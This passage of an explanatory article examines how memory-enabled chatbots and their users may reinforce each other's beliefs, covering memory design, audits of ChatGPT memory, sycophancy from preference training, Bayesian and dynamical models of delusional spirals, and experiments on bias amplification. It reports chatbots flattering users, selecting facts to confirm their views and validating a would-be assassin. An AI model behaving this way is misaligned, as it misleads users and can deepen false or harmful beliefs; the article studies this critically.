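# Feedback loops between personalised chatbots and their users' beliefs, expectations and emotional judgement

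## How a chatbot that remembers can form a loop with its user

A feedback loop between a chatbot and its user is a cycle in which the user's views shape the chatbot's answers and those answers shape the user's later views. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. At first these chatbots started every conversation from nothing. Since 2024 their developers have added memory, which consists of notes, summaries or past messages that a chatbot keeps and rereads in later conversations. Memory allows personalisation, which means using information about a user to tailor answers to them. It also allows opinions and moods the user expressed weeks earlier to influence new answers. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Mathematical models and a number of severe cases show reinforcement that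 keeps growing, while trials with ordinary users mostly find small effects, and often none from memory itself.

An invented example shows the cycle. Maya tells a chatbot that her friend Dana has cancelled dinner for the second time this month, and asks for help writing a reply that sounds less angry than she feels. The chatbot drafts the reply and stores a note that the user feels her friend Dana takes her for granted. Ten days later, Maya asks for ideas for a weekend away with friends. The model receives the note along with her question and recommends refundable bookings in case Dana drops out again. This reminds Maya of the dinner, which she had not been thinking about, and she mentions that Dana has also been slow to answer messages. The chatbot stores this as a second note. In the third conversation, Maya asks whether to confront Dana. The model has her two complaints and nothing from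 Dana's side. Dana's mother was in hospital that month, but Maya never heard about it, so the notes don't mention it. The model answers that Maya's frustration makes sense and that she deserves friends who show up.

Describing the mechanism is easier than establishing empirically how often something like this happens and whether Maya ends up thinking worse of Dana than she would have anyway.

### From a conversation to a note and back

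Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and Maya's conversations do not change them. Any information the model has about Maya must therefore be in the text it reads before it answers. Memory is software around the model that decides what goes into that text. Companies publish little about how their products work internally, but *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) describes a research system with the usual parts.

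In the first step, extraction, a language model condenses the conversation after every exchange into a short summary meant to hold only the important information. The system stores the summary as an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each stored memory also has a timestamp, some topic tags and links to the five memories most closely related to it, which the system updates when it adds the new one. The system also keeps a short profile of the user. The profile starts as a form with empty categories for name, age, interests, preferences, personality traits and preferred tone, and a language model fills them in as conversations go on.

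When a new message arrives, the system searches the archive for embeddings close to that of the message. (A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) The system uses the tags to widen the search, and also retrieves memories linked to the ones it finds. It checks whether the material is sufficient, consistent and specific enough to answer the question. The model that writes the answer then receives the retrieved material and uses the profile to suit content and style to the user.

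When Maya asks about Dana, the similarity search retrieves earlier text about Dana. If Maya mostly mentions her when something has gone wrong, the search will mostly return grievances, and the links will then bring in neighbouring ones. The checking step tests whether the notes are good enough to answer from, not whether they are fair to Dana. None of these steps is inherently biased towards complaints. If Maya had once described Dana driving her to the airport at four in the morning, the same search could have returned that.

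### What the main products keep

Among chatbots whose makers document this in detail, ChatGPT can draw on the widest range of information about a user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from autumn 2026, this includes past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT searches these sources only when the extra context is likely to help. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may be incomplete. They can also mark a subject not to be mentioned again, which reduces later references to it but does not delete the source.

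Much of this material now accumulates without the user asking. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of its current system, describes a background process that goes through many conversations and keeps rewriting a summary of the user. OpenAI judges the result by whether it carries useful context forward, whether answers follow the user's preferences, and whether the memory stays current. Staying current is simple for a July trip to Singapore, which the system can move into the past tense once the month is over, but harder for a bad mood about a friend, which has no set end date.

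Claude saves separate topics during a conversation, including the people in a user's life, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Memory is on by default for individual accounts. Claude does not save health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and even then it leaves out a few things, such as immigration status and criminal history. A quarrel with a friend is not among the sensitive subjects the page lists. On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations directly.

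Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes how Gemini, much like ChatGPT, determines whether past chats, standing instructions or data from apps such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube could help with an answer. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced a tool for importing preferences, relationships and whole chat histories from rival chatbots, so a description written by one company's model can continue to shape another's answers. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* reports that Google added a summary in November 2026 that users can view and change.

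Microsoft and Meta market memory in more intimate terms. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, quotes the head of Microsoft AI promising that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are", and Meta describing its app as "built to get to know you". Gaertner objects to such language because the stored log contains less of what people said than of what a system inferred they meant. Researchers have been able to check this claim, at least for ChatGPT.

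### What ChatGPT wrote down

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied the records of 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had obtained their data through their right of access under the EU's data protection law and donated it. The records contained 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the 80 people. The researchers traced each entry to the message that triggered it and searched that message for words such as "remember", "note that" and "store". Only 84 messages, 4%, contained one. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked, or at least without a request that a keyword search could detect. OpenAI's announcement, by contrast, describes this older system as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something.

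Dash and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, sort the entries by the kind of mental state they described, and two of the researchers checked a sample by hand. Some 52% of the entries held psychological information about the user, such as a fear of failure, especially over career decisions. Of these psychological entries, 73% concerned desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, while 14% concerned emotions and 11% beliefs. Emotions therefore appeared in about one in fourteen of all entries. This system stored much more information that could feed a loop based on goals and preferences than one based on feelings.

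The study's main accuracy figure, 84%, is the average share of words in a memory entry that also occurred somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The study describes this as 84% of the memories being grounded in what the user had said. Counting only the message that triggered the entry, the share was 47%. Dash and colleagues take the rise as a hint that old memories influence new ones. They may be right, but a longer text will contain more of any given set of words anyway. In a more informative test, GPT-4o classified 77% of the entries as stated by the user, either outright or in other words, another 14% as following logically, and 9% as having weak support or none. Some of the failures came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to. Others were small leaps, such as noting that a user likes Nirvana after a request for bands like Nirvana.

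So Gaertner's charge is true of a minority of entries. But recording the user's words accurately gives little protection in a case like Maya's. A note that faithfully records her complaint would pass all these tests, because they compare the memory with what she said, not with what Dana did.

In a second audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also found that over 95% of entries had followed no detectable request. The audit focused on health and gives examples of a subtler distortion, in which ChatGPT recorded a question about a passing symptom as a lasting condition. It does not count how often this happens. If the same happens with feelings, one evening's anger could be stored as a lasting fact about a friendship. Both studies cover the saved-memories list, which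 by September 2026 was no longer ChatGPT's default. Zaman and Hoque could not find memory entries in the data that users can now export, so nobody outside OpenAI can easily repeat the count on the new system.

### Why a chatbot tends to agree

Memory gives the model Maya's opinions. How the model uses them depends largely on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. A sycophantic chatbot may endorse a mistaken claim, drop a correct answer when the user asks "are you sure?", or praise poor work. It may also take the user's side when facts cannot settle who is right, as in Maya's third conversation. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University call this social sycophancy.

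The usual explanation for why chatbots tend to agree with their users is how companies train them. Once a model has learnt to predict text, people rank alternative answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This rewards answers that people approve of, so if raters even slightly prefer answers that confirm what they already think, the reward model learns that preference and training makes the chatbot more likely to give such answers. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that such training made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. A year later Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that human raters and reward models both sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a truthful one.

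A personalised answer need not be sycophantic. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a diver asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure under water. ChatGPT uses stored details of the diver's camera and two makes of flash to recommend a particular trigger, but it also gives the unwelcome warning that probably no single device will work with both makes. Notes about Dana could likewise prompt a chatbot to remark that this is the third complaint in a month and to ask what Dana's side might be. Researchers have tested chatbots directly to measure how far memory increases agreement in practice.

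### A fast loop and a slow one

The loop in Maya's story is fast, running over minutes or months within one person's conversations, and it works entirely through text. It does not strictly need memory, because a model rereads the earlier part of a conversation each time it answers. A delusional spiral, in which a user grows steadily surer of a false belief, can therefore in principle develop within one long conversation. Memory lets the loop continue from one conversation to the next. Maya can interfere with it by deleting the notes and the chats behind them, or by starting a conversation that does not use them.

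A slower loop runs through training. Many users react to a chatbot's answers, the company uses those reactions to train the next model, and the same users then talk to that model, with tastes the last one may have altered. According to OpenAI's help page, the company may use personal accounts' chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns the setting off. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, led it to praise trivial messages extravagantly and support dangerous decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The episode is good evidence that users' reactions can strongly affect a model through training, but it doesn't show whether the flattering model changed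 what users wanted.

A trial that switches memory on for some people and off for others, all using the same model, can detect what memory adds to the fast loop. Both groups receive the sycophancy that earlier users' approval has already trained into the model, so comparing them cannot detect it.

### What evidence has to establish

For the fast loop to do what its critics fear, four things must hold:

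1. The user changes the answers. With Maya's notes in front of it, the chatbot must answer differently from the same chatbot without them, and in the direction of her views. Researchers can test this with no human participants at all.
2. The answers change the user. People who receive such answers must come away with different beliefs, different expectations of others or different emotional judgement, meaning how they read feelings in a face, a situation or a relationship.
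3. The changed user feeds the next round. Maya must carry her altered view into what she writes next, and the chatbot must pick it up.
4. The result grows and does not fade. This is amplification, the case in which each turn of the loop leaves a belief, bias or feeling stronger than before.

Comparisons mislead most easily at the second link, because people who confide in chatbots a great deal may have been lonelier or angrier to begin with. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people to conditions by chance, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. They often report the difference as an effect size, d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. A d of about 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large. If scores follow a bell curve, 58% of the treated group score above the untreated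 average when d is 0.2, and 79% do when it is 0.8.

Even an exact d from a single conversation would not show whether the fourth link holds. Suppose a weekly conversation raises Maya's irritation with Dana by 10%, and ordinary life between conversations reduces it by 20%. Each week then multiplies the irritation by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and after ten weeks 28% of it is left. Without the chatbot 11% would be left, so the chatbot has slowed the fading without reversing it. If each conversation instead adds 30%, the weekly factor is 1.04, and after ten weeks the irritation has grown by almost half. Researchers would need to measure the same people repeatedly over weeks to tell these two situations apart.

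## Mathematical and psychological models of the loop

Whether Maya's irritation with Dana grows or fades depends on how much each conversation adds to it, which is hard to observe. Modellers instead assume values and work out what follows. Their models can show that such a loop can run away, and under what conditions. Experiments and records are needed to find out how often real users meet those conditions.

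### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user, who assigns a probability to each belief and revises it using Bayes' rule when she receives new evidence. If such a user can spiral into delusion, a spiral does not require careless or wishful thinking.

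The user is unsure about one yes-or-no question, H. In the paper's example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 that they are dangerous. The true answer is H = 1, and she starts at 50%. The conversation then runs in rounds of four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of such rounds.
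2. The chatbot privately collects some relevant facts, two in the simulations. Each resembles a headline that could point either way. It points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot picks one claim to report.
4. The user updates her belief on that claim and takes the new belief into the next round.

In the third step, the chatbot uses one of two strategies. Under the impartial strategy, it picks one of its facts at random and reports it truthfully. Under the sycophantic strategy, it reports whichever claim, true or false, will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced. It will support "safe" as readily as "dangerous". The sycophancy rate π is the probability that the chatbot uses the sycophantic strategy in each round. For now, the user does not know about the sycophantic strategy and takes every claim as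 an impartial report.

Chandra and colleagues call a delusional spiral catastrophic if the user's confidence in the false answer reaches 99% at any point within 100 rounds.

### Twelve confirmations

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its opposite. A headline about a bad reaction has probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so hearing it multiplies the odds on "dangerous" by 1.5. A user who starts at 50%, or odds of 1, moves to 60% after one such headline, 69% after two and 77% after three. She passes 99%, or odds of 99, after twelve, since eleven give odds of 86 and twelve give 130. A headline supporting the other side divides the odds by 1.5 and cancels one of these, so she needs to hear twelve more headlines suggesting danger than suggesting safety.

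With an impartial chatbot, the chance that the false side ever gets twelve claims ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, even in an endless conversation. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, each confirmation makes the next one more likely. A user who is 60% confident in the false opinion voices it in six rounds out of ten, and the chatbot confirms it every time. At 77% confidence, she voices it in nearly eight out of ten. Whichever answer gets ahead early tends to stay ahead, and with no honest information coming in, that answer is as likely to be false as true.

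Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. The rate of catastrophic spirals rose from close to zero at π = 0 to one half at π = 1, and was already significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1. As a control, they built a chatbot that made up random claims just as often, but without regard to the user's opinion. It also caused some spirals, but fewer at every setting above zero, so basing the claims on what the user had just said caused additional spirals.

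Between the extremes there is a tipping point. If the user's confidence in the false answer is b, the next claim supports that answer with probability 0.4(1 − π) + πb. At π = 0.5, this probability exceeds one half when b exceeds 60%, so after two confirmations of the false answer, a user will on average grow more confident in it. If π is below one sixth, the probability stays below one half however confident she is, and the evidence on average moves her back towards the true answer. She can then spiral only if, by chance, she sees a run of claims supporting the false answer.

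The value of π for real chatbots therefore matters a good deal. Chandra and colleagues give an order-of-magnitude estimate of 50% to 70%, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues (2025) with medical and mathematical questions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) note that models in the same tests behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but dropped a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Accepting a valid correction isn't necessarily flattery, so the relevant rate may be well under 50%. At 15% the modelled user usually recovers, while at 58% a couple of early confirmations can be enough to convince her of a false belief.

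### Misleading with true facts

Chandra and colleagues tested whether stopping the chatbot from making things up would prevent spirals. Their sycophant could report only true facts but still chose which one to report. Spirals became rarer, but their rate still rose with π and was again significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1.

Selection works because there is usually some evidence for either side. Each headline has a 40% chance of favouring the false answer. If the chatbot can choose between two headlines, the chance that at least one favours the false answer is 64% (1 − 0.6²). With ten, it is 99%. A chatbot with a search engine has far more than ten, so better access to facts makes one-sided answers easier to assemble. The user is misled because she treats the fact she receives as a random draw, when the chatbot has picked it to suit her.

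Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Their chatbot generates examples as if the user's current hypothesis were true. Across many users, the mix of examples exactly matches what the users already expected, so their average belief doesn't change. But each user sees a long run of examples that fit one hypothesis and grows steadily more confident in it, so users who started with a wrong hypothesis stay wrong.

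They tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two", and an example like 8-10-12 fits both rules. Over three rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied further sequences. When these came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, 5.9% did, about as few as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses (8.4%), and confidence rose by a comparable amount in both groups. When they told it to make people feel intelligent, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with its ordinary behaviour, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the compliments. Dropout was highest in the random group, but far too low to explain a fivefold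 gap. The experiment supports the selection mechanism only for a puzzle in which people had no personal stake, over about five minutes.

### A user who knows about sycophancy

The other remedy is to warn people. In this version of the simulation, the user knows exactly how the chatbot works, except for its value of π. She starts by treating every value as equally likely, then updates both her estimate of π and her belief about vaccines in each round. On average, she estimates π well. When the chatbot nearly always agrees with her, she notices and discounts what it says, so her belief about vaccines stays near 50%.

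Spirals became much rarer at every setting, but the rate was still significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It fell again from 0.6, where the flattery is too obvious to miss. When Chandra and colleagues combined the remedies by pairing the informed user with the factual sycophant, the rate exceeded the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. The factual sycophant misled the informed user more often than the chatbot that invented claims did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting true claims leaves fainter statistical traces than inventing them.

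A user who knows how often the chatbot is sycophantic still can't tell which answers are sycophantic. Ignoring every answer would mean losing the honest ones, so she gives each answer less weight, but sometimes enough sycophantic answers come in a row to mislead her. Chandra and colleagues compare this to an economics result by Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in which a prosecutor raises the conviction rate by choosing what to investigate, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

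The remaining risk is small, however, because any Bayesian who starts at 50% and has a correct picture of her source can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of π she thought possible. Within the model, then, a warning almost solves the problem. Chandra and colleagues answer that small rates matter at scale, and cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. A better reason for doubt is that real users are not ideal Bayesians. In two well-known cases, users suspected that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

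### What other people contribute

The modelled user hears only from the chatbot, and other sources could change the result considerably. Suppose the false belief is that Dana takes Maya for granted, and seven agreeable answers have made Maya 94% sure of it. If friends then make four remarks in Dana's favour, each as strong as one of the chatbot's answers, three net confirmations remain and Maya's confidence falls to 77%. Seven such remarks would return it to 50%. If Maya instead learns that Dana's mother was in hospital, and takes this to favour the innocent explanation by twenty to one, that fact alone cancels about seven confirmations and lowers her confidence to 46%.

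Friends are not always right. If three in five of their remarks point to the truth, as with the headlines, each remark moves Maya towards the truth by only a fifth of a step on average. Each answer from a chatbot with π = 0.5 moves an already convinced user two fifths of a step the other way on average, so offsetting it takes two ordinary remarks. Offsetting an answer from a fully sycophantic chatbot takes five. Someone who discusses a friend with a chatbot ten times as often as with other people is therefore close to the isolated user of the simulation, while someone with the opposite habits is far from it. Timing also matters, because an early remark changes what Maya says next and therefore what the chatbot confirms.

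Other people can also worsen a person's distress. Chandra and colleagues mention co-rumination, in which adolescent friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed.

The model also assumes that every answer is fresh evidence, whereas Maya's chatbot draws only on her two complaints. An ideal Bayesian would count each complaint once, however many answers repeated it, and would never reach twelve, but a real person may well count the repeats.

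The sycophancy rate is also fixed for the whole conversation, although a real chatbot's rate may vary with the subject, the length of the exchange and the latest update.

Finally, the simulated chatbot has no stored memory and responds only to the opinion it has just heard, which slows the loop slightly. A user who is 90% sure still voices her doubts in one round out of ten, and the chatbot then supports those doubts. If it used stored notes to support her usual opinion, it would reinforce that opinion in those rounds too. But notes that recorded her doubts, or Dana's kindnesses, could slow the loop further. The model cannot show which effect is larger.

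### Beliefs that fade by themselves

In Chandra and colleagues' model a belief stays where it is until the next message. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, let it drift back. They track x, the logarithm of the odds on the false belief, which is zero at 50%. For a user with no prior leaning either way, it changes at the rate

dx/dt = ax − 2r sinh x

The first term is the push from the chatbot. Its strength a is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery, so the push disappears if either is zero. The second term is the pull back towards doubt, at a speed set by r. The function sinh x is close to x when x is small and grows exponentially when x is large. Near 50%, x therefore changes at a rate of roughly (a − 2r)x, so a slight leaning grows only if a exceeds 2r and dies away if a is smaller. This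 is the same condition as in Maya's case, where the weekly factor had to be greater than 1.

Above the threshold, the belief grows until the pull equals the push. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, twice the threshold, confidence settles at about 90%. A researcher who measured such a user only after the belief had settled would see no growth and might wrongly conclude that the chatbot was having no effect, when the loop was in fact holding the belief in place.

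In the earlier arithmetic, every opposing remark cancelled one confirmation. In this equation, a steady stream of opposing evidence subtracts a constant from the right-hand side, and it has little effect until it is strong enough. With the same values, a stream of strength 0.5 lowers confidence in the false belief only from 90% to 87%, but one of just over 0.9 lowers it to about 8%. If people work like this, a friend's first few objections may seem useless shortly before they succeed. Ghosh and colleagues also find that a chatbot which picks true facts to suit the user is harder to counter than one which invents them, because the evidence itself then feeds the loop. They have not estimated a or r from data, so the equation describes how the process could behave, but not which side of the threshold most users are on.

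### The psychiatric account

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from people who are lonely, frightened or fond of the chatbot, unlike the simulated users above. (*Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.) The paper proposes a process called bidirectional belief amplification, in which human biases and chatbot tendencies reinforce each other. People give extra weight to what fits their beliefs, reason towards comforting conclusions and attribute human qualities to machines. Chatbots flatter users and adapt to whatever role a conversation suggests. When a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it in fluent, friendly prose. The user then restates it more firmly, and the firmer statement becomes part of the text that shapes the chatbot's next answer.

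Personal memory adds to that text. Dohnány and colleagues also warn that if developers train the memory search on what people prefer, it may learn to retrieve the memories that users like to see, much as people recall selectively.

The account suggests that people with psychiatric conditions are most at risk. People with psychosis tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence. Someone for whom each agreeable answer triples the odds that a belief is true needs five confirmations to become more than 99% sure, rather than the twelve calculated earlier. People with psychiatric diagnoses are also more often isolated, so they have fewer people to contradict them, and those with social anxiety may prefer a companion that cannot reject them.

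To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user and another play the chatbot. Each conversation lasted ten turns and opened with the user worrying that coworkers had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The simulated users varied in paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy scored every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, the chatbot's paranoia in one message predicted the user's in the next (a coefficient of 0.374), and the user's predicted the chatbot's (0.450). The analysis controlled for the pairing, the point in the conversation and each side's previous level.

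The influence ran both ways, as Dohnány and colleagues had predicted. But the "user" was the same kind of language model that makes chatbots agreeable, and may well have been easier to sway than a person. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to be paranoid, to imitate what long use might produce, so the experiment doesn't show that long use makes chatbots paranoid. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation reveals little about human thinking and that much of their proposal is speculative. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) have since found some support in human conversations. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, they report that two-way influence fitted the chat logs of 19 people with delusions better than influence from the user alone, though patterns over time don't prove causation.

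*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a later review, puts more weight on personalisation. It describes not only sycophancy but also how chatbots mirror a user's wording and build content around the user's history and ideas for as long as the user wants to continue. It too presents the combined effect as a hypothesis.

### When the user is the only source

In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that people can hallucinate with a chatbot. In her view, the usual account, in which chatbots "hallucinate" at people by stating falsehoods, covers only half of the problem. Her argument rests on the theory of distributed cognition, according to which thinking takes place partly in the tools and people around us. The theory's standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook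 in place of his memory. Osler imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot with memory instead. If it includes an invented museum among his favourite places, the error becomes part of his remembering and not just a false statement he has read.

In the cases that interest Osler most, the error starts with the user. The main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion that he was an assassin, received admiring replies, and in 2021 entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill the Queen. On Osler's reading, the chatbot helped Chail store and develop a plan, as a notebook would. It also responded like another person, and people rely on others to confirm that what they perceive is real. Chail was psychotic at the time, and Osler calls it speculative that the chatbot's agreement helped turn the delusion into action.

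The argument also covers everyday quarrels, where it reveals a gap in the simulations. Osler describes asking Claude how to recover an inheritance that the user's mother was hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepted the story and offered advice. A chatbot cannot check such claims, because nobody has recorded the facts and many of the claims are matters of interpretation. Chandra and colleagues' factual chatbot can look up headlines that exist independently of the user, but all the information Maya's chatbot has about Dana came from Maya, so reporting it accurately or selecting from it at random would not help.

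In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) examine what happens to such a belief after the conversation ends. They define belief offloading as using something outside oneself to form, maintain or revise a belief, as one might use a phone to store a number. They count a case as belief offloading only if the user holds the belief partly because of the chatbot's output, reasons or acts on it, and keeps doing so over time and in other situations. The new belief may then alter related ones in a cascade.

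Guingrich and colleagues give an example close to Maya's. A user asks for help raising a problem with a partner, and the chatbot drafts the message but adds that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate. The drafting is ordinary offloading of mental work. The exchange becomes belief offloading if the user adopts the judgement, starts an argument because of it, and later sees other things the partner does as inconsiderate too. Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with delegation, in which the chatbot collects the arguments and the user decides.

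The simulations leave out the user's actions, which can also feed the loop. If Maya picks a quarrel with Dana and Dana stops calling, Maya's next complaint will be accurate. By agreeing with Maya, the chatbot will have helped to create the evidence for its own view, and checking the notes against the facts would reveal no error.

The concept is harder to apply than to define, because the first condition requires knowing whether Maya would have come to think badly of Dana on her own. Guingrich and colleagues also argue that memory biases a chatbot's answers towards what the user already believes, but they infer this from how language models predict text and do not measure it.

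### The slow loop and the crowd

When a chatbot learns from its users' opinions and passes them back, users who never meet can influence each other. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop can fix a whole population on a false belief. In their model, each user makes noisy measurements of an unknown quantity and combines them with the chatbot's opinion, which is pooled from the users' opinions. Because the users treat the chatbot as an independent source, they count their own views twice and become overconfident. The chatbot then learns this inflated confidence, and the next round inflates it further.

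The outcome depends on how much weight the chatbot gives each user's opinion relative to its own (λ₁) and how much weight each user gives the chatbot's (λ₂). With N − 1 users and one chatbot, each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, the recycled confidence dies out and new measurements bring everyone to the truth, but if it is above 1, the recycled confidence outgrows the measurements. In simulations, beliefs converged on the true value when the factor was 0.9, and every run ended on a false value when it was 1.1. With 100 users, the factor exceeds 1 if both weights are above 0.1.

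Qiu and colleagues' formula only partly supports their claim that personalisation merely shrinks the echo chamber from everyone to a single user. For one user, the condition for lock-in becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so if Maya gives the chatbot's view half the weight of her own, the chatbot must give hers more than twice the weight of its own. A very sycophantic chatbot might do that, but this threshold is much higher than 0.1. In this model, a crowd that shares one chatbot locks in more easily than a person with a private one, unless people trust the chatbot less as the crowd grows.

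The evidence from actual use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 people who used OpenAI's models through another website, and measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. It also turned downwards when the site switched to newer versions. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active individuals across those switches, all six measures of variety fell, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They do not know why the drops occurred. Variety of concepts is also only a distant proxy for belief, since people can write about fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them.

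Assuming that everyone uses the same chatbot is also a simplification. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) models several competing chatbots. Users tend to choose the one closest to their own politics, but they also favour the one they used last. Each chatbot then shifts towards the average feedback from its users, while a second force pulls it back towards a neutral position. With competing chatbots, the slow loop can separate groups of users as well as merge them, and a person who never turns memory on can still end up with a chatbot that leans towards their politics.

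## Laboratory experiments in which people absorb a machine's bias

The models described so far assume a value for how far a person moves towards a machine's answers. Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured this in experiments with 1,401 people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Their first experiment is a small version of the slow loop, in which people's answers train a machine and the machine's answers then reach other people.

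### A slight lean towards sadness

Fifty people each judged whether the faces in 100 arrays of 12 were on average more sad or more happy, and saw each array for half a second. The faces were blends of a sad and a happy photograph of the same person, numbered from 1 (entirely sad) to 50 (entirely happy), so every array had a correct answer, which was "more sad" if the average number was below 25.5. For each array, the researchers also built a mirror version by replacing each face numbered r with one numbered 51 − r, so exactly half of the arrays were more sad.

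A person's bias is the share of "more sad" answers minus one half:

Bias = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ)/n − 0.5

Here n is the number of arrays, and C is 1 for each "more sad" answer and 0 for each "more happy" one. Someone who answers "more sad" for 70 arrays out of 100 has a bias of 0.2.

The group answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a small but statistically significant bias (d = 0.34). Most of the bias came from the first quarter of the task, when the figure was 57%. It then fell to 52%, so people largely corrected themselves with practice.

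Glickman and Sharot then trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition program, on all 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of them sad. It classified 65% of the 300 arrays as "more sad". When trained on the correct answers instead, the same network was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias, so the bias came from the human answers and how the network learned from them.

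### Why noisy answers make a network exaggerate

People's answers were noisy as well as biased, matching the correct ones only 63% of the time. To test whether the noise mattered, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on two artificial sets of labels, both leaning three percentage points towards "sad". One set was correct except for the 3% of labels switched to "sad", and the network trained on it reproduced the three-point lean exactly. The other set was random, with 53% "sad" labels, and the network trained on it answered "sad" for every array.

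When the labels have nothing to do with the faces, the network's best strategy is to always answer "sad". If 53% of the labels are "sad", this matches 53% of them, while answering "sad" at random 53% of the time matches only 50.2% (0.53² + 0.47²). Training rewards matches, so it pushes the network towards the more common answer whenever the faces are little help in predicting the labels.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) had already calculated, in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, how strong this effect should be when the two kinds of case form overlapping bell curves. If three quarters of the cases are of one kind and the curves' centres are only half a standard deviation apart, the most accurate classifier chooses the more common label almost every time.

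But their formula explains only part of the network's bias towards "sad". The network matched people's answers 69% of the time. If the curves are far enough apart to allow that, and 53% of the labels are "sad", the formula gives about 55% "sad" answers, whereas the network gave 65%. Leino and colleagues describe a second cause: with too little data, standard training gives too much weight to weak clues, and if most of these point to the same answer, the errors add up in its favour. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that the strength of amplification in image classifiers was related to their accuracy, capacity, overconfidence and amount of training data, and that it could vary greatly during training. Glickman and Sharot got similar results with other network designs, but there is no reason to expect the same rise from 53% to 65% in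 a different system.

### What new people learned from the network

Another 50 people first judged 150 arrays alone and then 300 with the network. For each of those 300, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. They changed 33% of their answers when the network disagreed and almost none when it agreed. Without a partner, people changed about 4% of their answers.

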